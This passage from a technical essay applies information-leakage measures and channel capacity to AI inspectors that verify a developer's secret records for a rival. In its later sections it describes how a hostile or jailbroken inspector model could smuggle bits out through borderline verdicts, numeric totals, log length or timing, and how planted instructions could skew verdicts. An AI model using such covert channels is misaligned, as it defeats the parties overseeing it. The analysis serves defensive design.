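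The method's weakness is that someone has to fill in the gain table. Multiplying every entry by the same number doesn't change the leakage, but adding a constant does. If each entry in the rough-guess table were higher by 1, the lower-limit inspector's leakage would fall from 0.42 to 0.17 bits, so the analyst has to decide what counts as zero gain. The inspected party also has to know what its rival wants, unless it settles for the channel's min-capacity, which is an upper bound on the leakage for all gain functions by another of their theorems.

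### Rare outputs that reveal everything

V′ and V_g′ are averages over the verdicts, so a verdict that rarely occurs adds little to them, however much it reveals. Suppose the secret is the developer's training method. The rival gives the standard method a probability of 0.9 and one unusual method a probability of 0.001, and spreads the rest over many others. The inspector returns Error for the unusual method, because it cannot parse that method's log files, and True for every other method. An Error therefore identifies the method with certainty. But V′ is 0.9 + 0.001, so the min-entropy leakage is only 0.0016 bits. The Shannon leakage is about 0.011 bits.

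The low average is little help to a developer that uses the unusual method. The rival estimates the chance of an Error at one in a thousand, but this developer's inspection produces one every time.

An average can still reflect rare but revealing outputs. If an inspector prints a random 64-bit key once in a million inspections, its min-entropy leakage is about 44 bits, because a one-in-a-million chance of seeing the key is far greater than the 2⁻⁶⁴ chance of guessing it. Averaging hides these outputs most when the rival already has a good guess, because they then barely improve the average chance of a correct one. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) warns more generally that such outputs can make averaged measures severely underestimate the risk.

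Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, illustrate the problem with two channels that have three equally likely secrets and three outputs.

| Secret | First channel: a | b | c | Second channel: a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Both channels raise the chance of a correct guess from 1/3 to 2/3, so both leak 1 bit. But in the first channel, output c appears one time in six and makes the rival certain that the secret is 3, while no output of the second channel makes the rival more than two-thirds sure.

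### Measuring each output separately

The obvious remedy, comparing the rival's best chance of guessing the secret after one particular verdict with its best chance before, can give negative leakage. Soares and colleagues repeat an example in which a secret has three possible values with probabilities 7/8, 1/16 and 1/16, and the output rules out the first. The two remaining values are equally likely, so the rival's best chance falls from 7/8 to 1/2 and its Shannon entropy rises by a third of a bit. Leakage is negative by either measure, even though the rival has learned that the most likely value is wrong.

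Soares and colleagues attribute the fault to using one set of probabilities both to choose the guess and to score it. The output shows that the rival's original guess was wrong. Scored with that knowledge, the guess had no chance of being correct, so the output raised the rival's chance from zero to a half. Their measure therefore takes two distributions, the attacker's belief and a baseline that is as close to the truth as the analyst can get. They intend it for monitors that watch a running system and stop the system when too much has leaked.

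Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues keep the rival's prior as the only baseline but consider every possible aim. The pointwise maximal leakage of an output y is

ℓ(y) = log₂ max_x P(x | y) / π(x)

that is, the logarithm of the largest factor by which the output raises the probability of any secret. They prove that this is also the most that y can raise an attacker's expected gain under any non-negative gain function. If no secret's probability grows by more than a factor r, no guess's expected gain can grow by more than r either. A rival that values each secret in inverse proportion to its prior probability achieves the full factor, since all its guesses were equally good beforehand.

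This measure is never negative and is zero only if the output is equally likely under every secret. In the example from Soares and colleagues, the two surviving values become eight times as probable, so the output leaks 3 bits. In the running example, a False from the noisy inspector raises the probability of "over" from 0.10 to 0.42, so it leaks 2.07 bits. A True from the same inspector leaks 0.23 bits, and a False from the exact inspector leaks 3.32 bits.

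For a deterministic inspector, ℓ(y) is the surprisal of the verdict, so rarer verdicts leak more. The "violation" verdict that appeared 1% of the time leaks 6.64 bits, although that inspector's Shannon leakage was only 0.081 bits. The Error verdict in the training-method example leaks almost 10 bits.

An inspected party could insist that no output ever leak more than a stated amount. That limit holds however the rival processes the verdict afterwards. A weaker guarantee allows the limit to fail with some small probability δ, but later processing can make it fail more often. *Information Leakage Envelopes* (Saeidian, Pinzón and Palamidessi, 2026) gives an example with four equally likely secrets and four outputs. Two of the outputs leak 2 bits each but each appear only 5% of the time, and the other two leak 0.15 bits each. The channel therefore keeps to a limit of 0.15 bits with 90% probability.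 If each rare output is merged with a common one, the observer can no longer tell them apart and has less information than before. But both merged outputs leak 0.26 bits, so the 0.15-bit limit now fails every time.

They fix this by considering every way of processing the output and stating the highest probability of exceeding the limit under any of them. That can be hard to compute, so they also derive an upper bound on this probability from maximal leakage, the average-case measure. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the average of 2^ℓ(y), and a positive quantity can rarely exceed its average by a large factor. If maximal leakage is 1 bit, an output that leaks more than 5 bits has a probability below 1/16. An average-case certificate therefore limits the probability that the rival sees a very revealing verdict, but not how much that verdict reveals.

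If the prior is unknown and we want to avoid averages, a leakage limit must hold for every output under every prior. *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions* (2026) restates a theorem of Issa and colleagues that such a limit is equivalent to local differential privacy, which caps the ratio between an output's probabilities under any two secrets. The noisy inspector meets such a limit. It returns False with probability 0.80 for a run over the limit and 0.05 for a small one, a ratio of 16, so no verdict can leak more than 4 bits whatever the rival believes. The exact inspector meets no finite limit, because the less likely the rival thought a violation was, the more it learns from a False. Any inspector that does meet a finite limit must either sometimes report a violation by a developer that complied or never report a violation.

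## Channel capacity: bounds that hold whatever the receiving party already knows

The capacity of a channel is the largest average leakage its table allows under any prior, so a limit on capacity limits average leakage for every prior. An inspector that never errs can meet such a limit, although it cannot meet one that applies to each verdict separately.

### Why a certificate should not name a prior

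The inspected party does not know what its rival's intelligence service believes. It could ask, but the rival would have a reason to lie, because an honest answer would disclose what its spies had found. Those beliefs can also change. If a defector describes the developer's chips a year after the parties sign a certificate, a leakage figure calculated from the old prior may be wrong, even though the inspector has not changed.

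Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2014) point out in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* that people choose passwords far from uniformly, so assuming that every secret is equally likely does not remove the difficulty. They add that the value of a fact can change, since somebody's favourite dish may be harmless information today but become sensitive once medical researchers link it to a disease. They therefore look for bounds that hold for any prior and any gain function (the table of what each guess is worth to the attacker). *Capacity* (2020), a book chapter by the same six researchers, examines the worst leakage a defender might face from a given channel.

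Shannon capacity is the largest Shannon leakage over all priors π, and min-capacity is the largest min-entropy leakage:

Shannon capacity = max_π I(X;Y)

min-capacity = max_π log₂(V′/V)

In communication engineering, the sender can choose how often to use each signal, and so can choose the prior that gets the most information through. The maximum over priors also gives a developer an upper bound on leakage that holds whatever a rival already believes, even though the developer does not arrange its secrets to suit the rival. The table compares both capacities with the leakage under the usual prior of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

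| Inspector | Shannon leakage, usual prior | Shannon capacity | Min-entropy leakage, usual prior | Min-capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.47 bits | 1 bit | 0.32 bits | 1 bit |
| Noisy | 0.20 bits | 0.48 bits | 0.20 bits | 0.81 bits |

The exact inspector's Shannon leakage is highest when the rival thinks a violation is 50% likely. For the noisy inspector, the worst prior assigns about 53% probability to a small run and 47% to one over the limit, because the verdicts differ most between these two sizes.

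### The formula for min-capacity

Finding Shannon capacity usually takes a numerical search over priors. Min-capacity needs only one pass through the table:

min-capacity = log₂ Σ_y max_x C(x,y)

That is, one adds up the largest entry in each column and takes the logarithm. For the noisy inspector, the largest entries are 0.95 and 0.80, which add up to 1.75, and log₂ 1.75 is 0.81.

The lecture slides *Quantitative approaches to information protection* give a short proof. V′ is the sum, over the verdicts, of the largest value of π(x)C(x,y). Each π(x) is at most V, the highest prior probability, so each term is at most V times the largest entry in its column, and V′/V is at most the sum of the column maxima. When all secrets are equally likely, every π(x) equals V, and the ratio equals that sum. A rival with no idea of the secret gains the largest factor because it starts from the lowest chance.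 Other priors can also reach the maximum. For example, a rival that is sure the run was either small or over the limit, and thinks the two equally likely, also gains a factor of 1.75 from the noisy inspector.

The formula needs the whole table. Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016), in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, note that people often cannot compute a system's table exactly, because the system is too complicated or depends on unknown factors. But every entry in the table is a probability, so no column maximum exceeds 1, and their sum cannot exceed the number of columns. This gives

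min-capacity ≤ log₂(number of possible outputs)

An inspector that can answer only True, False, Unsure or Error leaks at most 2 bits by this measure, whatever its table contains. A deterministic inspector reaches the bound if each verdict is the answer for at least one secret. Min-capacity is also at most the logarithm of the number of possible secrets, because the column maxima cannot add up to more than the sum of all the entries, which equals the number of secrets since each row sums to 1.

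The bound from counting outputs also holds even if the rival knows something about the inspector's random choices. The earlier inspector that combines one secret bit with a random key bit returns True if they differ. Both rows of its table contain 0.5 and 0.5, so the column maxima add up to 1 and the min-capacity is zero. For a rival that holds the key, the verdict depends only on the secret, and the corresponding table has a min-capacity of 1 bit. An analyst who used the first table for this rival would underestimate the leak, whereas counting the two possible verdicts gives a bound of 1 bit with either table.

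If the rival can also choose the question, each question has its own table. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, proves that the capacity is then the largest min-capacity among those tables, so the rival cannot increase it by choosing questions at random. If the inspector is deterministic, the capacity is determined by the largest number of different verdicts that the possible secrets could produce for any one question. A question that gets the same verdict for every secret has a count of one and leaks nothing.

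### The miracle theorem

Min-capacity is defined for a rival that tries to guess the whole secret in one try, but it also bounds the gain of every other kind of rival. Alvim and colleagues proved this in 2012 and called it the Miracle Theorem. For every prior and every non-negative gain function, seeing the verdict multiplies the rival's expected gain by at most 2 to the power of the min-capacity.

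The proof takes three lines. Let M_y be the largest entry in column y. Then

V_g′ = Σ_y max_w Σ_x π(x) C(x,y) g(w,x)

≤ Σ_y M_y max_w Σ_x π(x) g(w,x)

= V_g × Σ_y M_y

The second line replaces each C(x,y) with M_y. This cannot lower the total, because M_y is at least as large as C(x,y) and π(x)g(w,x) is never negative. M_y is the same for every secret, so it factors out of the inner sum. The rest of the expression is V_g, the expected gain before the verdict, and Σ_y M_y is 2 to the power of the min-capacity.

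The theorem fails if gains can be negative. Suppose a rival guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question gains 1 if right, loses 1 if wrong, and gets 0 if it declines to guess. At even odds its expected gain is 0. An exact verdict raises this to 1, an infinite factor. Adding 1 to every gain removes the negative numbers, and the expected gain rises from 1 to 2, the factor that 1 bit allows. An analyst who needs to model penalties can shift the gains this way, but the bound then applies to the shifted gains.

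No smaller factor would hold for all rivals, even if the inspected party knew the prior. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues show in their 2014 paper that for any prior that gives every secret a nonzero probability, there is a gain function whose leakage equals the min-capacity. It values a correct guess of each secret in inverse proportion to that secret's probability. For example, the inspector whose min-entropy leakage was zero is right 80% of the time about a developer that the rival thinks 90% likely to have complied. The gain function could then value a correct "violated" at 1 and a correct "complied" at 1/9. Before the verdict, either guess has an expected gain of 0.1. Afterwards the rival does best to follow the verdict, which raises its expected gain to 0.16. The increase is a factor of 1.6, or 0.68 bits, which is the inspector's min-capacity. The paper's example is a cancer test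 that leaks nothing to someone guessing the diagnosis when one patient in 125 is ill, but leaks 0.87 bits under the corresponding gain function.

### Secrets that are not in the records

The rival may want to know something that the inspector never reads. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues repeat Cynthia Dwork's example of an attacker who knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. Statistics on Lithuanian women's heights would then reveal Turing's height. Similarly, if a rival's spies know how the release date of the developer's next model depends on the size of the developer's largest run, the rival can learn about the date from a verdict about the run.

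The miracle theorem extends to these secrets. Let z be the fact the rival wants, and let P(z|x) describe how it depends on the records x. If guess w is worth g(w,z), then its expected worth when the records are x is Σ_z P(z|x) g(w,z). This is a non-negative gain function on the records, so the same limit applies. The argument requires only that the verdict depend on z through the records alone. The limit holds even if the inspected party does not know about the correlation, which somebody may discover years later.

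Information theorists reached the same quantity by starting from these hidden facts. Issa, Wagner and Kamath, in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, define maximal leakage as the logarithm of the largest factor by which an output can raise the chance of guessing any function of the secret, including randomized functions. They prove that it equals log₂ Σ_y max_x C(x,y), where the maximum covers only secrets with nonzero probability. Maximal leakage therefore equals min-capacity unless the rival has ruled out some secrets, in which case it can be smaller. For example, a rival learns nothing from the exact inspector if it is already certain that the developer complied.

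Their proof splits each secret into equally likely pieces, as the running example shows. Suppose the rival wants to know where the run took place. A small run could have used any of four sites, a medium run any of three others, a large run either of two more, and a run over the limit only one. If the sites for each size are equally likely, the usual prior gives each of the ten sites a probability of 0.1. If the noisy inspector returns True, the rival names a site for small runs, and if it returns False, the rival names the site for runs over the limit. The rival's chance of being right is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80, or 0.175. This is again 1.75 times its chance before the verdict, a leak of 0.81 bits, although the same verdict leaks only 0.20 bits to a rival guessing the size.

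Issa and colleagues also let the attacker choose what to guess after seeing the output, give an approximate answer, make several guesses or maximise an arbitrary gain function. The largest possible factor is the same in each case.

### Why Shannon capacity is not a safe substitute

Shannon capacity is never larger than min-capacity. Shannon leakage is the average of log₂(C(x,y)/P(y)) over secrets and verdicts, where P(y) is the overall probability of verdict y. Replacing C(x,y) with the column maximum M_y can only raise this average. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, and the average of M_y/P(y) over verdicts is Σ_y M_y. So under every prior, Shannon leakage is at most log₂ Σ_y M_y, which is the min-capacity.

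The two capacities are equal for deterministic inspectors. Smith's program that prints a 64-bit secret whenever the secret is a multiple of 8 has a Shannon leakage of only 8.17 bits under a uniform prior, but both of its capacities are about 61 bits. In that case, measuring Shannon leakage under the worst prior is enough to reveal the danger.

Shannon capacity can be much smaller than min-capacity when the inspector is noisy. If a verdict on a yes-or-no fact is wrong 49% of the time, its Shannon capacity is about 0.0003 bits and its min-capacity is about 0.029 bits, roughly a hundred times as much. Issa and colleagues prove that this ratio grows without limit as the error rate approaches one half. The gap arises, they explain, because Shannon capacity reflects only those functions of the secret that a receiver could reconstruct almost without error. A limit on min-capacity restricts both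 Shannon capacity and the rise in the chance of a correct guess, but a small Shannon capacity does not guarantee that this rise is small.

### What b bits mean for different secrets

If the min-capacity is at most b bits, the rival's chance of guessing a secret after the verdict, averaged over all verdicts, is at most

min(1, 2ᵇ × chance before the verdict)

The table applies this to three secrets, assuming that all values of each secret are equally likely beforehand. The secret with 2²⁰ (about a million) possible values might be a particular combination of training settings.

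| Secret | Chance before | Limit with b = 1 | Limit with b = 20 | Limit with b = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no fact | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One choice among 2²⁰ | 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻¹⁹ | 1 | 1 |
| 256-bit key | 2⁻²⁵⁶ | 2⁻²⁵⁵ | 2⁻²³⁶ | 2⁻¹⁷⁶ |

If the limit on the rival's chance of guessing a secret is 1, the certificate guarantees nothing for that secret. One bit can reveal a yes-or-no fact completely, and twenty bits can identify one combination of settings among a million. An inspector that may print any ten 8-bit characters can reveal at most eighty bits, which still leaves the rival at most a 2⁻¹⁷⁶ chance of guessing the key, or about one in 10⁵³.

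The 256-bit key stays safe even if the rival can test many guesses. The theorem covers this case because allowing k guesses is just another gain function. A rival that tests 2⁸⁰ keys has a 2⁻¹⁷⁶ chance of success before any leakage and at most a 2⁻⁹⁶ chance after 80 bits leak. A 128-bit key would be less secure. After the same leakage, the bound on the chance of success with one guess would be 2⁻⁴⁸, so a certificate could no longer rule out success by a rival that tests 2⁴⁸ keys.

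The inspected party can lengthen its keys but not most of its other secrets. Ten characters of text are far too few to reveal a 256-bit key but enough to name a training method. Issa and colleagues make a similar separation when they split the guessing limit into two factors. The system's designer controls 2ᵇ but not how easy the secret was to guess in the first place.

### Ratios and differences

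A certificate in bits limits the ratio V′/V, so a harmless leak can look alarming. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues describe a system that raises the chance of a correct guess from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁷⁰⁰. The ratio is 2³⁰⁰, but a correct guess is still extremely unlikely. The program that prints one random user's password leaks 10 bits both to an attacker that wants the entire database and to one that would accept any password. The chance of success rises by less than 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰ for the first attacker and by 0.999 for the second.

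Differences can also mislead. Rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and from 0.000001 to 0.300001 are the same difference, but the second turns an almost hopeless attack into a promising one. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues suggest, as a rough rule, treating leakage as significant only when both the ratio and the difference are large. The difference is more useful when gains are in money, because the attacker can compare it with the cost of the attack. If a key is worth $100 million, doubling a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing it is worth ten cents, and doubling an even chance is worth $50 million.

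The worst difference is harder to calculate than the worst ratio. For a one-try guess, it occurs when the secrets in some subset are equally likely and the rest are impossible, but a table with n secrets has 2ⁿ − 1 such subsets. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues prove that deciding whether the worst difference reaches a given threshold is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large table. With four secrets, one can check all 15 subsets. The noisy inspector's worst case is a rival that considers "small" and "over" equally likely and rules out the other sizes. Its chance of guessing correctly rises from 0.5 to 0.875. When all four sizes are equally likely, the chance rises by the same factor, but only from 0.25 to 0.4375.

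A limit on the ratio of V′ to V also limits their difference. V is at least V′/2ᵇ, so V′ − V is at most V′(1 − 2⁻ᵇ), which is at most 1 − 2⁻ᵇ because V′ cannot exceed 1. Issa and colleagues use this argument to show that the chance of guessing any function of the secret rises by at most 1 − 2⁻ᵇ. A certificate for 1 bit allows a rise of up to 50 percentage points, and a certificate for a tenth of a bit allows less than 7. At 20 bits the limit is 99.9999 points, which is practically no protection. When b is large, a developer learns more by multiplying its own estimate of the rival's chance of guessing each secret by 2ᵇ.

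### Limits in bits per second

Computer security has an older practice of limiting the rate of leakage, which grew out of work on covert channels. A covert channel lets a program pass information in violation of a system's security policy, for example by varying how long a shared machine takes to respond. Millen (1987) connected these channels to Shannon's information theory. Earlier models had recorded only whether information flowed, not how fast.

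The US Department of Defense had already set bandwidth thresholds for covert channels in 1985. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of its criteria for evaluating secure computers, classes any channel above 100 bits per second as high-bandwidth, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It classes channels below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings, and calls for the ability to audit any that might exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds. *SC-31*, in the catalogue of security controls from the US standards institute NIST, still requires organisations to look for covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth.

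The guideline allows slow channels because removing them can make a system much worse for its legitimate users. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, analyse a database in which every user with a copy of a record must agree before anyone can change it. A spy can send a 1 by refusing and a 0 by agreeing. Random refusals by the other users would add noise to the signal, but they would also block honest updates. If 15 users each refuse at random 10% of the time, an update needs almost five attempts on average by their formula.

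A rate of 1 bit per second also transmits a 256-bit key in under five minutes. At the auditing threshold, it takes about 43 minutes. Even a much lower rate may be no safer. Moskowitz and Kang show that a channel with zero capacity can still deliver a short message perfectly. In their example, the first bit takes 1 clock tick to send, the second takes 2, the third takes 4, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the long-run rate falls to zero, but 4 bits get through in 15 ticks. If a tick lasts a microsecond, 20 bits take about a second. Another of their zero-capacity channels sends 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and only noise afterwards.

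The problem is that capacity averages over unlimited time. Moskowitz and Kang propose to supplement it with a "small message criterion" that specifies how many bits may leak, in how much time and with what accuracy. Min-capacity already accounts for message length if it is calculated for everything the rival sees in a fixed period. It is 4 bits for 15 ticks of the slowing channel and 100 bits for the first tick of the other. One True-or-False verdict a month is less than a millionth of a bit per second, far below any threshold in the guideline, but a single verdict can reveal whether the developer uses a particular method.

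Whether to limit the rate of a leak or its total size depends on the secret. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* distinguishes systems whose security fails once a small, fixed amount of information escapes from systems that fail only if information escapes fast enough for long enough. A rate limit can be enough for a developer's model weights, which may fill terabytes and might take centuries to copy through a slow enough leak. The key that decrypts those weights is only 256 bits long, so it needs a limit on the total.

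## Bounding an opaque inspector by restricting its outputs

An output gate is a small program between the inspector and the receiving party that lets only listed values through. If the list has m values and the receiving party sees nothing else, the min-capacity is at most log₂ m bits for any inspector, even a model that is badly trained, follows instructions planted in a file, or was built by the rival to steal secrets. The inspected party has to check the gate and its surroundings, which are ordinary code and hardware, but does not have to understand the model.

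### Why the bound holds for every inspector

Suppose the inspector reads the records x and writes some text z, perhaps a thousand-word report. The gate reads z and releases a verdict y. If C is the inspector's channel table and G is the gate's, the combined table has the entries

P(y|x) = Σ_z C(x,z) G(z,y)

Information theorists call this a cascade. By the data-processing inequality, processing a signal never adds information about its source, so I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z). Espinoza and Smith (2012), in *Min-entropy leakage of channels in cascade*, prove that the min-entropy leakage of a cascade likewise never exceeds that of its first channel. So nothing the rival does with a verdict after receiving it can increase the leak. But this bound does not help against an opaque inspector, which is the first channel and might leak everything it reads, so the gate has to limit the leak.

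Espinoza and Smith show that, under a particular prior, the later channel's leakage does not limit the leakage of the whole chain. Suppose a developer uses one of ten equally likely training methods, the inspector answers False for exactly one of them, and the gate passes the answer on unchanged. Anyone could guess the inspector's answer correctly 90% of the time without seeing it, so the gate leaks only 0.15 bits about that answer. But seeing the verdict doubles the chance of guessing the method, from 0.1 to 0.2, so the chain leaks 1 bit about the method. An engineer who measured only the gate's leakage on typical traffic would therefore certify too low a limit on what the verdict reveals about the method.

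Capacity does not have this problem. Espinoza and Smith prove that the min-capacity of a cascade is at most that of either channel. For the gate, the reason is short. Each entry of the combined table is an average of entries from one column of G, weighted by how often the inspector writes each text, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. So

max_x P(y|x) ≤ max_z G(z,y) ≤ 1

Summing this over the m verdicts gives at most m. The min-capacity is the logarithm of that sum, by the column formula that Mestel credits to Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, so it is at most log m. The proof assumes nothing about the inspector except that each row of C sums to 1, so retraining, jailbreaking or replacing the model changes C but not the bound.

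Since the gate protects the developer's secrets, the receiving party could supply a model that it trusts to give true verdicts and keep the weights to itself. Hiding the weights would also make the model harder to fool. Shumailov and colleagues warn that an open model lets an adversary prepare misleading inputs offline.

### What the parties must trust instead

The gate has to write out its own copy of the verdict or accept only one exact spelling. The filter in Rowstron's system accepts only four words, all in lower case. If it ignored capitalization and forwarded whatever the model wrote, there would be 16 ways to write "true", 32 each for "false" and "error", and 64 for "unsure", for a total of 144 outputs, which can carry 7.2 bits instead of 2. Silence counts as an output too. Shumailov and colleagues describe a camera system that alerts a landlord only if a tenant has badly damaged the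 property, so the landlord also learns something from a day without an alert. A crash would add another output unless the gate converted it into one already on the list.

The gate is useless if the inspector can reach the rival by another route. Most designs therefore run the inspector in a trusted execution environment, a region of a processor whose memory the machine's owner cannot read. The hardware signs a fingerprint of the program it is running, so outsiders can check that it is the agreed one. In 2025 Shumailov and colleagues noted that the graphics chips used for large models lagged behind ordinary processors in this kind of protection. The H100 and H200 did not keep data in memory confidential or guarantee its erasure, so operators had to isolate the machines and switch them off and on between uses. Shumailov and colleagues also imagine a stricter version in which the model is built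 into a chip's circuits. The parties would X-ray the chip, compare it with the blueprints and run it inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

Response time has to be constant, or it becomes an output as well. Rowstron suggests answering every question after a fixed delay, such as 20 minutes, but did not implement this. Forty questions would take more than 13 hours, whereas Rowstron's full audits of research code took 20 to 85 minutes.

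The inspector must also retain nothing between inspections. Otherwise, its verdicts on one developer could reveal another developer's records from an earlier inspection, and a limit on that earlier session would not cover these bits. Rowstron's system keeps no data after a session ends, and Shumailov and colleagues want models that cannot alter their own state.

The receiving party needs some of these assurances too. A developer that controlled the gate could turn every False into a True.

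### Choosing the list of outputs

Shumailov and colleagues call their proposal Trusted Capable Model Environments. The parties agree beforehand on a model, a prompt, and limits on the model's inputs and outputs. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores customers' data unsafely. The model reads the code and the database but may answer only YES or NO, so its output is limited to 1 bit.

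In another example, two companies want to know how many age ranges their customer bases share, and the approved output is a floating-point number. Such numbers commonly take up 32 or 64 bits, and a hostile model could use nearly all of them for a message. If there are five age ranges, an honest answer is a whole number from 0 to 5. Allowing only those six values reduces the limit to 2.6 bits and still gives the companies the answer they wanted.

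Software can make this kind of choice automatically. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a Microsoft system that protects AI agents from instructions hidden in emails and web pages. A separate model with no access to tools reads the suspicious text and must answer in a set format, which the software enforces by blocking any other output as the model writes. Fides ranks these formats by how much information they can carry, from a Boolean (yes or no) up to a choice from a fixed list and then free text. If the agent only needs to know whether an email asks for a meeting, it gets a Boolean, so the email's author can influence its next step by at most 1 bit. Fides uses this limit mainly to protect the agent from the text, but it also limits how much of the text can leak out.

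Ranking output types is less precise than counting bits. A list of a million options ranks below free text but can carry about 20 bits. Combining Booleans does not raise their rank, so an agent could collect a hundred of them without changing the label. A leakage limit therefore also needs a counter. Costa and colleagues note that Fides does not stop an observer from inferring information from timing or from which tools the agent calls. With its security policies on, Fides stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against hidden instructions. But the tested version left out the enforced formats, so that result is not evidence about the 1-bit limit.

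### A test on 21 codebases

Rowstron's system, Agentic Witnessing, has had a more relevant test. A model on the receiving side breaks a broad request into narrow questions. The inspector lists, searches and reads files through an interface the developer provides, and answers each question with one of the four verdicts. Before the session, the developer signs a ticket that caps the number of questions, for example at 40, and the number of file requests per question. With 40 questions and four possible verdicts for each, there are 4⁴⁰, or 2⁸⁰, possible transcripts, so the limit is 80 bits. If the session can end early, there are more possible transcripts, but they raise the limit by less than half a bit.

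Rowstron tried this on 21 published papers whose code is public, treating the code as private. There were five broad requests:

- whether the code implements what the paper describes
- whether the paper's results came from it
- whether it is complete and tested
- whether it is of production or prototype quality
- whether its cryptography is correct

For the first request, the system answered yes for 18 codebases, partly for two and no for one. For the second, it answered yes for 19 and no for two. Rowstron examined the five answers that weren't yes and thought they seemed correct. In a second run, the asking side received a randomly chosen wrong paper each time, and all 42 answers to these two requests were no.

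The other three requests hardly depend on the paper, yet 18 of their 63 answers changed when the paper did. Rowstron found that the changed answers were close to the borderline. Borderline cases are the ones a signalling inspector could exploit, and this result suggests they are common. But some of the variation may come from the asking side's model, which summed up many verdicts in each one-word answer.

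As a check, Rowstron gave the coding tool Gemini CLI full access to the same code. It agreed with every answer to the first two requests and disagreed with 11 of the other 63. In one case, Agentic Witnessing had called a codebase complete when, according to the tool, the source files were empty shells. The check is fairly weak because both systems used Google's Gemini models and the tool had access to the original answers.

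The audits used 38 questions on average. Seven of the 21 used more than 40, and the longest used 54, which could reveal up to 108 bits. The five final answers had only 512 possible combinations, or 9 bits. In the longest audit, the receiving party could therefore have received up to twelve times as much information as it asked for. If the model that plans the questions also ran behind the gate, only the final answers would need to come out, but the receiving party would have to trust that model without seeing its intermediate steps.

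The tests also did not meet the assumptions behind the 80-bit limit. Rowstron describes one mode in which a small open model runs entirely inside protected hardware, and another in which the inspector sends what it reads to an outside company's model. All the reported audits used an outside model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so the provider received parts of the code with no gate in between. The developer can choose a provider it already has a confidentiality agreement with, but that offers little protection if the provider is based in the rival state. The tests also only emulated the protected hardware, using an ordinary processor.

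Even with real hardware, the receiving party would get more than the verdicts. At the end of a session it receives an encrypted log of the model's reasoning, which only the developer can open. Encryption normally hides a message's contents but not its length, and the model can affect the length because it writes much of the log. A length with 65,536 possible values could carry another 16 bits. The developer could prevent this by padding every log to the same size or by not handing the log over. Each signed verdict also depends on a hash, a short fingerprint of everything the model has read, so the count assumes that nobody can recover the files from the fingerprint.

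Rowstron used an automated prover to confirm that an outsider cannot derive the private files from the protocol's messages. The proof treats the files as a single item that an attacker either obtains or does not, so it does not rule out a leak of 80 bits.

### Signed plans

The parties can also settle the list of outputs in a contract that the hardware enforces. In *Auditor-in-a-Box* (Rinberg et al., 2026), both sides sign a plan that fixes the inputs, the model, its prompts, any ordinary code and the outputs. Protected hardware runs this plan and nothing else. The last step can be a few lines of deterministic code that limit the output to 1 bit per run, whatever the model did earlier.

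*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* applies the same idea to an AI company that monitors its customers' chats. Requests outside the agreed scope never run, and both sides must sign again to change the scope. In Rinberg and colleagues' sample plan for such monitoring, an automated check compares each request with the agreed policy. If a language model makes that comparison, the limit on topics is only as reliable as the model's judgement, but the limit on bits does not depend on that judgement.

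The worked example from Rinberg and colleagues releases more than one bit. A lab asks what share of a user's conversations concern work, and the system releases the totals. With 1,000 conversations, the work total has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry about 10 bits. They write that the user learns that nothing else was taken. That is right if the classifier is honest, but a hostile one could use the total to encode 10 bits about anything in the conversations. The lab could read the message without knowing the true share. The filter also scans for personal details, but a number chosen as a code would pass that scan.

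The prototype runs on real protected hardware. Rinberg and colleagues warn that its data are not secure, because anyone can sign in as either party. They also warn that nobody with a motive to break the system has yet tried.

### Which bits leave, and whether the verdict is true

A one-bit gate cannot distinguish a True that means "complied" from a True that means "uses the unpublished method". But a yes-or-no verdict that always reported the method could not also report compliance, so testing the inspector on records with known answers would soon expose it. A more dangerous inspector reports compliance accurately on almost every record and leaks information on only a few, where a wrong verdict looks like an ordinary mistake.

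The bound also does not measure accuracy. In a small experiment, Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model now long out of date, whether proposed three-colourings of 1,000 random graphs were valid, meaning that no two connected points shared a colour. It was right 35% of the time, worse than a coin toss, yet every answer would have passed through a one-bit gate.

Planted instructions can also make the verdict wrong, and Rowstron sees no practical way to keep them out, because the inspector has to read the developer's files. Instead, the system takes fingerprints of all the files before the session and has the developer sign a record of what the model read. A developer who cheats leaves signed evidence, but that evidence stays in the developer's hands. A court could order a company to produce it, but a state seeking it from a rival state may have no court to turn to.

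Rinberg and colleagues suggest naming several models in the plan and picking one at random when it runs, so that planted instructions would have to work on all of them. They also suggest that each side put its own secret detector in front of the model to catch such instructions. The receiving party's detector would then read the developer's records, and the receiving party could send itself a signal through whether the detector blocks an inspection. Rinberg and colleagues say that such a detector may release only a little information, but the certificate should count that information too. With three possible outcomes (True, False and Blocked), the limit rises from 1 bit to about 1.6 bits.

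### A false alarm as a signal

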